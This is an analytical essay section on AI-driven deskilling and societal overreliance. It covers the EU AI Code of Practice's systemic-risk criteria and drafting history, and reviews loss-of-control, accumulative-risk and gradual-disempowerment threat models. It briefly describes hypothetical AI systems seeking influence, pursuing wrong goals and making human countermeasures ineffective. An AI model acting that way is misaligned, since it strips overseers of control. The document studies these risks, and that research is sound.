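Deskilling is hard to classify as a systemic risk mainly because such a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those of the most advanced models. Much simpler tools, such as the calculator or the software in the Polish colonoscopy study, may also erode skills, and a student can avoid learning to write essays by using a model well behind the frontier. Deskilling may well increase as models improve, but the code treats growth with capabilities as only a contributing characteristic of systemic risk.

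Ibrahim and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad deskilling is the best answer to this objection. If only the most advanced models are good enough for professionals to hand over most of their work, a broad loss of skill could be specific to those models, at least at first.

The argument becomes weaker with time, because the legal standard is relative to the most advanced models available. A model that is among the most advanced today may be ordinary in two years, when cheaper models can do the same work. If people lost a skill over twenty years, they would have used many successive models, most of them behind the frontier for much of the time they were in use. At almost any point, a provider could argue that older models would have caused the same loss.

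Reach is much easier to establish. If one hospital's doctors lose a skill, the hospital can hire others who still have it, but this stops working once every hospital uses the same kind of model. Reach also affects reversibility. The Code counts a harm as difficult to reverse if repairing it would take extraordinary effort, resources or time. A country with nobody left to teach a skill would meet that test, although this conclusion depends on the scenario.

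The speed criterion weighs against treating deskilling as a systemic risk, because deskilling is gradual. Samwald and colleagues treat high velocity as relevant because a harm that arrives quickly may outpace efforts to contain it. A slow harm leaves more time to act, but only if someone notices it. The first draft of the code, which the European Commission released in November 2024, described risks as gradual or sudden and as open or hidden. The final criteria include speed but not visibility, so they do not account for how easily a loss of skill can go unnoticed.

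The criterion for cascading harm refers to triggering other systemic risks or chain reactions, and whether this harm qualifies depends on how strictly one reads that wording. If few programmers could read code unaided, a country would have more trouble recovering from a cyberattack, but their lack of skill would not have started the attack. The loss of skill could still reinforce itself, since fewer experts means fewer teachers, which gives employers another reason to rely on AI.

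Asymmetry is similarly complicated. The loss of skill results from many decisions by employers, schools and users, not from a few actors. But if one large supplier withdrew its model, that single event could expose the missing skills everywhere at once.

A risk with all six of the Code's contributing characteristics would still fall outside Article 3(65) if it were not specific to high-impact capabilities. Deskilling would be a better candidate if the Code simply counted characteristics. There is a reasonable case for including a broad loss of professional judgment, but a cautious company lawyer could also reasonably argue for leaving it out.

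### How human agency left the drafts

The drafters gradually reduced the list of mandatory risks, while the status of human agency first rose and then fell.

| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Human agency |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Signatories may consider it when identifying further risks |
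| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; manipulation; discrimination; loss of human oversight | Signatories must consider large-scale negative effects on it |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; manipulation; loss of control | Not named |
| Final version, July 2025 | The same four | Not named |

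None of the four versions lists overreliance by users as a risk. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) included "system-wide reliance on a small number of models", but as a source of single points of failure. That would cover hospitals that cannot operate during an outage, but not doctors who lose their skills while the model is running.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) narrowed the mandatory list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. The drafters considered some of the removed risks serious, but better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or through EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets. They also changed "loss of human oversight" back to "loss of control" because stakeholders had found the original label clearer. Their explanations of the changes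 to the risk lists do not mention human agency.

The argument about other laws is weak for deskilling, since Article 14 creates no duty to preserve a skill. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), identifies further gaps. A product can run on a model with systemic risk without being a high-risk system. The law on online platforms requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. CDT was concerned with discrimination and privacy, but its points also apply to dependence on a chatbot that falls outside both sets of rules.

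CDT mainly objected to requiring a direct link between a risk and a model's most advanced capabilities. It argued that the drafters should also consider the scale at which widely used models amplify existing risks, since under the Act systemic risk increases with reach. Deskilling would then be much easier to classify as a systemic risk. However, the restriction has a basis in Article 3(65) of the Act, which includes the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities".

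Critics also disagreed about which risks had enough evidence. CDT (2024) had complained that the first draft favored theoretical safety risks over documented harm to fundamental rights. In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a group of organizations protested that the third draft had made measures on fundamental rights and child sexual abuse material voluntary. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, objected to the mandatory list itself. Its *EU AI Act* (2025) accepted cyberattacks as a measurable risk but argued that developers had no established scientific way to show they had properly assessed the other three. Adding society-wide deskilling would have invited the same objection, because a developer cannot measure it by testing a model before release.

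The final version made the wider types of risk a firmer part of the procedure. Its examples include public mental health, economic security and concentration of power, which the third draft had not named, but it did not restore human agency.

### What companies would have to assess

Each signatory must write a framework for managing systemic risk and send the AI Office a report on each model before release. The report must describe how the company searched for risks under the five headings. The AI Office could therefore ask a company why it rejected dependence as a risk or did not consider it.

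The public may see less. The third draft required companies to publish such documents only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and CDT criticized the change for making secrecy the default. A company may have assessed dependence even if its public summary leaves it out.

Google's safety framework covers much the same risks as the four that the Code makes mandatory, and it has no threshold for dependence. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the Code. The sample is meant to address potential catastrophic risks, and METR cautions that it may not fully follow the Code. A company that started from this sample could easily overlook a loss of skill that never leads to a catastrophe.

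If a company did classify deskilling as a systemic risk, it would have to estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm. The Code does not assign a severity to any risk in advance. For the four mandatory risks, companies must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, but for other risks they may use different criteria if such tiers are unsuitable. A company could, for example, track how many professionals can still do a task unaided after a year of using its model. Samwald and colleagues allow for surveys, expert panels and research with universities, which could help supply such figures.

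Finding a remedy would be harder. The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering a model's output, training it to refuse requests and limiting who has access. A company could adapt some of these, perhaps by having the model ask trainees for their own answer first, but it cannot make a hospital schedule regular practice without AI. If the risk remained unacceptable, the company would have to restrict the model or keep it off the market. Few companies would want to withhold a model because professionals relied on it too much, so they have a strong incentive not to classify deskilling as a systemic risk.

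## Frameworks that count it as a civilization-scale risk

The EU's code leaves companies to decide whether a society's dependence on AI is a serious risk. Several other works start from the premise that it could be catastrophic or existential. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. An existential risk is worse because it threatens humanity's long-term potential. Loss of skill is a minor concern in most of these works. They focus mainly on the possibility that people will hand over control to AI and be unable to take it back.

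### The UK government's paper on frontier AI

The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* served as background for the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, though the government states that the paper does not represent official policy. Its chapter on loss of control treats overreliance by ordinary users as one step in the gradual handover of decisions to AI, and therefore as part of the same process as humanity's loss of control.

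As AI systems improve, organizations have stronger economic and competitive reasons to hand control to them. Users who overestimate AI's reliability come to depend on it for more critical tasks. Once production depends on AI, keeping or restoring human control costs more, and removing AI from a complex system may be risky. Society could then drift in a direction that harms its long-term interests, even if no developer intended this and many people can see it happening. The UK government compares the difficulty of stopping this drift to that of stopping climate change.

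The most useful part of this argument is that taking control back gets harder over time. A hospital that has replaced one scan reader in ten can reverse its decision by hiring, but if it has also closed its training program, it must rebuild that first while its patients wait.

The evidence in the footnotes becomes weaker at each step. For misplaced trust, the UK government cites a Deloitte survey in which 43% of generative AI users wrongly believed it always gave factually correct answers. For overreliance on AI in important tasks, it cites the review by Passi and Vorvoreanu. For the final step, in which society drifts away from its own interests, it cites speculative essays on what such a failure might look like.

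The paper also uses "misaligned" for two different problems. Its examples include algorithms that increased the consumption of extremist content and medical software that misdiagnosed patients. The medical software may simply have been unreliable, in which case a better product would solve the problem. But a system that competently pursues the wrong goal becomes more dangerous as it improves.

The UK government reports that many experts think loss of control could be "permanent and catastrophic", while many others consider it very unlikely. It doesn't rate the severity of the gradual handover of control separately from that of AI systems that seek influence. The evidence for high severity is expert opinion, consisting of warnings from the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and a one-sentence public statement about extinction that doesn't mention dependence.

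One of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) describes the AI systems of the time as relatively easy to control, partly because they needed human prompting. That need limited how much control people could hand over to AI. AI agents now carry out long tasks with little prompting, so this limit has largely disappeared.

An annex to the paper, the Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI*, is more explicit. It defines existential risk as human extinction or societal collapse. The UK government's online version lists overreliance as one of three pathways to catastrophic or existential risk. The other two are misalignment and a single point of failure, in which one company's model controls or underlies several key systems. In the overreliance pathway, people give AI more control over critical systems and become "irreversibly dependent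 on systems they don't fully understand", and nobody can control the failures that follow.

The Government Office for Science also says that to pose an existential risk, a model must control important systems and be able to manipulate them while making countermeasures ineffective. Overreliance does not quite meet this condition, which describes active loss of control. Under overreliance, countermeasures fail because people can no longer run the systems themselves.

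The definition of existential risk also excludes some of the harm from overreliance. If no one in a country could ever again read a medical scan without software, but the software kept working, the country would have suffered neither extinction nor collapse.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, defines existential risk more broadly, to include an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. She distinguishes two ways AI could cause such an outcome.

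A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligent AI system. In the standard thought experiment, an AI system told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the world's resources, including human bodies, into paperclips. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions. Each one may be manageable, but together they weaken society's ability to recover, until even a modest further shock can cause an irreversible collapse.

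Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis to explain how a local disturbance might spread through connected systems, such as markets, governments and armies. For example, one AI model might produce an error that other models then build on. The effects could amplify one another, and past some threshold the whole system would change abruptly.

Her main illustration is set in 2040, when five problems have been growing for years: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroding trust, economic destabilization, and rights violations. A cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Years of fake content have left people too distrustful to cooperate, governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

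The five problems don't include overreliance or loss of skill, although the people in the scenario depend heavily on AI assistants. The omission is surprising because a society's ability to recover depends largely on what its people can still do. If engineers could restart the power stations by hand, the same attack might cause a terrible month instead of a permanent collapse. Deskilling therefore fits the accumulative hypothesis well, because it makes other disruptions harder to survive.

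The collapse in this account is unrecoverable, so its severity is the highest possible. Kasirzadeh gives no probability and calls for computer simulations to test the hypothesis further. She sees no inherent reason to consider accumulative risk less plausible than decisive risk, which may be right, but both risks could still be unlikely.

Taxonomies usually separate social risks from existential ones by how widely the harm spreads and whether people can recover from it. Kasirzadeh rejects this separation because social risks can combine into an existential one. If she is right, experts who rate overreliance in isolation would understate its severity, even with a rubric that has a column for lost skill. She recommends that oversight bodies in different sectors share data about emerging risks, much as financial regulators do, and that central bodies oversee the most advanced AI.

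Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic as a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but it is weaker evidence that a global shock would be irreversible, because most economies and supply chains recovered.

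### Enfeeblement, production webs and disempowerment

The Center for AI Safety, a research organization, has done much to popularize the term "enfeeblement". *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, by Dan Hendrycks, who co-founded the center, and Mantas Mazeika, lists enfeeblement as one of several speculative hazards, along with weaponization and deception. The paper doesn't give enfeeblement its own severity grade, but it is an analysis of existential risk. Of all these accounts, this one is closest to the last stage of the radiology case, because humanity loses its know-how as well as its self-government.

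*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), one of the taxonomies in Slattery and colleagues' MIT database, sorts societal-scale risks by who is accountable for them. It puts dependence under "diffusion of responsibility", the type for harms with no single creator to blame. In its main story, automated companies increasingly trade with one another and outcompete firms that keep human workers. Living standards rise at first. By the time people realize that the companies no longer serve them, they need the companies' products too much to shut them down. The story ends at best in decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine, and at worst in extinction. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) tells a similar story in which people lose their economic and political power to robots and most people starve, although nobody intended to kill them.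 Both stories are meant to show how a catastrophe could happen, but neither gives a probability.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) places the harm in three connected systems: the economy, culture and the state. If these systems no longer need human labor and thought, people could lose their influence permanently, even if every AI system follows its instructions. The paper calls this an existential catastrophe that could plausibly lead to extinction. It distinguishes absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which people may remain wealthy but have little influence. It regards even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential, whereas the Government Office for Science's definition would not count it as existential.

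### From one user to a civilization

These works emphasize different parts of the path from a careless user to a damaged civilization. Together, their arguments suggest five premises:

1. Dependence on AI is widespread.
2. It is correlated, meaning that many institutions would be in trouble at the same time.
3. Those institutions keep no human fallback.
4. The loss of skill outlasts a generation.
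5. Something then goes wrong, or people lose their leverage over the institutions that govern them.

There is good evidence that many people use AI and that some trust it too much. There is much less evidence of lasting dependence, since the Polish colonoscopy study covers only a few months. Critch and Russell count harm to individuals as societal in scale once it is widespread enough. But a million people who make unrelated mistakes at different times do not endanger a civilization, so the argument for a civilization-scale risk must also show that the mistakes are correlated.

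Correlation can make simultaneous failures far more likely. Suppose ten hospitals each have a 1% chance of losing their scan-reading software on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten lose it on the same day is 0.01^10, or one in 10^20. If all ten depend on a single supplier whose outages are the only cause of failure, the chance is 1%.

Some evidence supports this premise. A small number of companies control leading AI research, and many other businesses build on their models. Systems from different suppliers can also fail together. In the "flash crash" of 2010, which Critch and Russell discuss, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage, which suggests that a human fallback is also valuable. Worldwide correlation is less certain. Jedlička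 (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China because their institutions differ so much.

The claim that almost every important institution will give up its fallback is conjecture, based mainly on reasoning about incentives. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and individuals will invest less in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over. A medical student, for example, might avoid radiology years before software can do the whole job. Critch and Russell write that companies could lose to cheaper competitors if they keep people in their operations. These pressures are real, but governments can counteract them where failure would be dangerous. The EU AI Act's requirement for competent overseers may do so indirectly.

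The idea that the loss would outlast a generation is also conjecture. Critch and Russell offer an analogy with ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up protecting the trees. But the ants' dependence is biological, and a child born in a country without radiologists can learn to read scans as well as any other child. The country would need teachers, textbooks and years of practice cases. AI could help with the teaching while it still worked, but the danger is that nobody would see a reason to start training radiologists until it stopped working.

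The last premise covers two outcomes. In one, the AI fails and people cannot cope. Software failures and cyberattacks are common, so some failure is almost certain eventually, but only scenarios such as Kasirzadeh's support the claim that one could be large enough to damage civilization.

In the other outcome, people lose their leverage. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and therefore depend less on taxing their citizens. Such governments can become less responsive to the public, and AI profits might have the same effect. Oil revenue does not always do this, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But AI could weaken people's leverage further than oil does, because even the richest oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, and AI might replace them too.

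Citizens who could still do every job would have less influence if nobody needed their work. Deskilling matters much more in the scenario where the AI fails, because it determines whether people can take over its work.

An argument that needs five uncertain premises is also less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be 0.8^5, or about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%. These figures are only illustrations, but they show how a chain of plausible steps can lead to an unlikely conclusion. The scenario in which people lose their leverage may need fewer steps.

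### Can societies recover the skills they need?

History gives a good reason to doubt this chain. Machines took over weaving, washing clothes and much of arithmetic without leaving societies helpless. People moved on to other work and kept the old skills where they still mattered. They have also revived neglected skills. The US Navy cut back celestial navigation training after satellite positioning arrived, then restored it over concerns that an enemy could disrupt the satellites. A country that noticed its last radiologists retiring could likewise decide to train new ones.

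Jedlička criticizes Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing feedback that makes the risks worse while ignoring feedback that would slow them. In his view, they treat people as passive onlookers, although workers and voters may organize against AI, as Hollywood writers did in 2023 when they demanded rules on its use. He thinks highly skilled professionals may be better placed to resist than workers in earlier waves of automation.

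Jedlička's criticism is partly right but overstated. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk includes temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues also ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička himself concedes that revolts like that of the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 often had only a short-lived direct impact. Resistance may also be dangerous, since he expects that AI could lead to serious conflict between people who depend on it and people it has displaced.

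The best reply to the historical objection is that AI could replace judgment in general, whereas earlier machines replaced particular skills. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a calculator, which does the arithmetic but still needs a person who knows which calculation to make and what the result means. AI can increasingly do those things too. Workers who lost a task to an earlier machine could move to more complex work, but they won't have that option if AI does the complex work as well.

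People also use general judgment to decide which skills to keep. The Navy restored celestial navigation because its officers could recognize the weakness of satellites and weigh it against the cost of training. A navy that had left such assessments to AI might never have noticed the problem, and might even have had to rely on AI to judge whether relying on AI was safe.

The objection is convincing for single skills. If only radiologists' skills declined, a country would still have other doctors, universities and public officials who could recognize the loss and repair it. The reply is more persuasive if AI replaces expert judgment in most fields at once, because the people who would organize a recovery would also depend on AI.

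That condition is demanding, however, because AI would have to be good enough for people to hand over nearly all their judgment, and people would have to choose to do so. People still play chess decades after computers overtook the best human players, because they enjoy it. Many would also go on raising children, arguing about politics and settling disputes even if a machine could give better advice, so some general judgment would probably survive. Expert judgment is more vulnerable, because few people do work such as reading medical scans for pleasure.

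Past recoveries are therefore reassuring about the loss of narrow skills, but much less so about a general loss of judgment, which no earlier machine could have caused. It is reasonable to rate the severity of such a loss as civilization-scale, because if humanity could neither run its institutions nor judge how well AI ran them, it would have lost control of its future. The case that this is likely is much weaker, mainly because there is very little evidence that societies would abandon every fallback and fail to rebuild for a generation.

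Researchers could collect better evidence on both points. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount they spend without supervision. Those figures would mostly measure leverage. To find out whether a human fallback still exists, a country would need to test every few years how well its professionals work without AI, and count the people who can still teach their skills.
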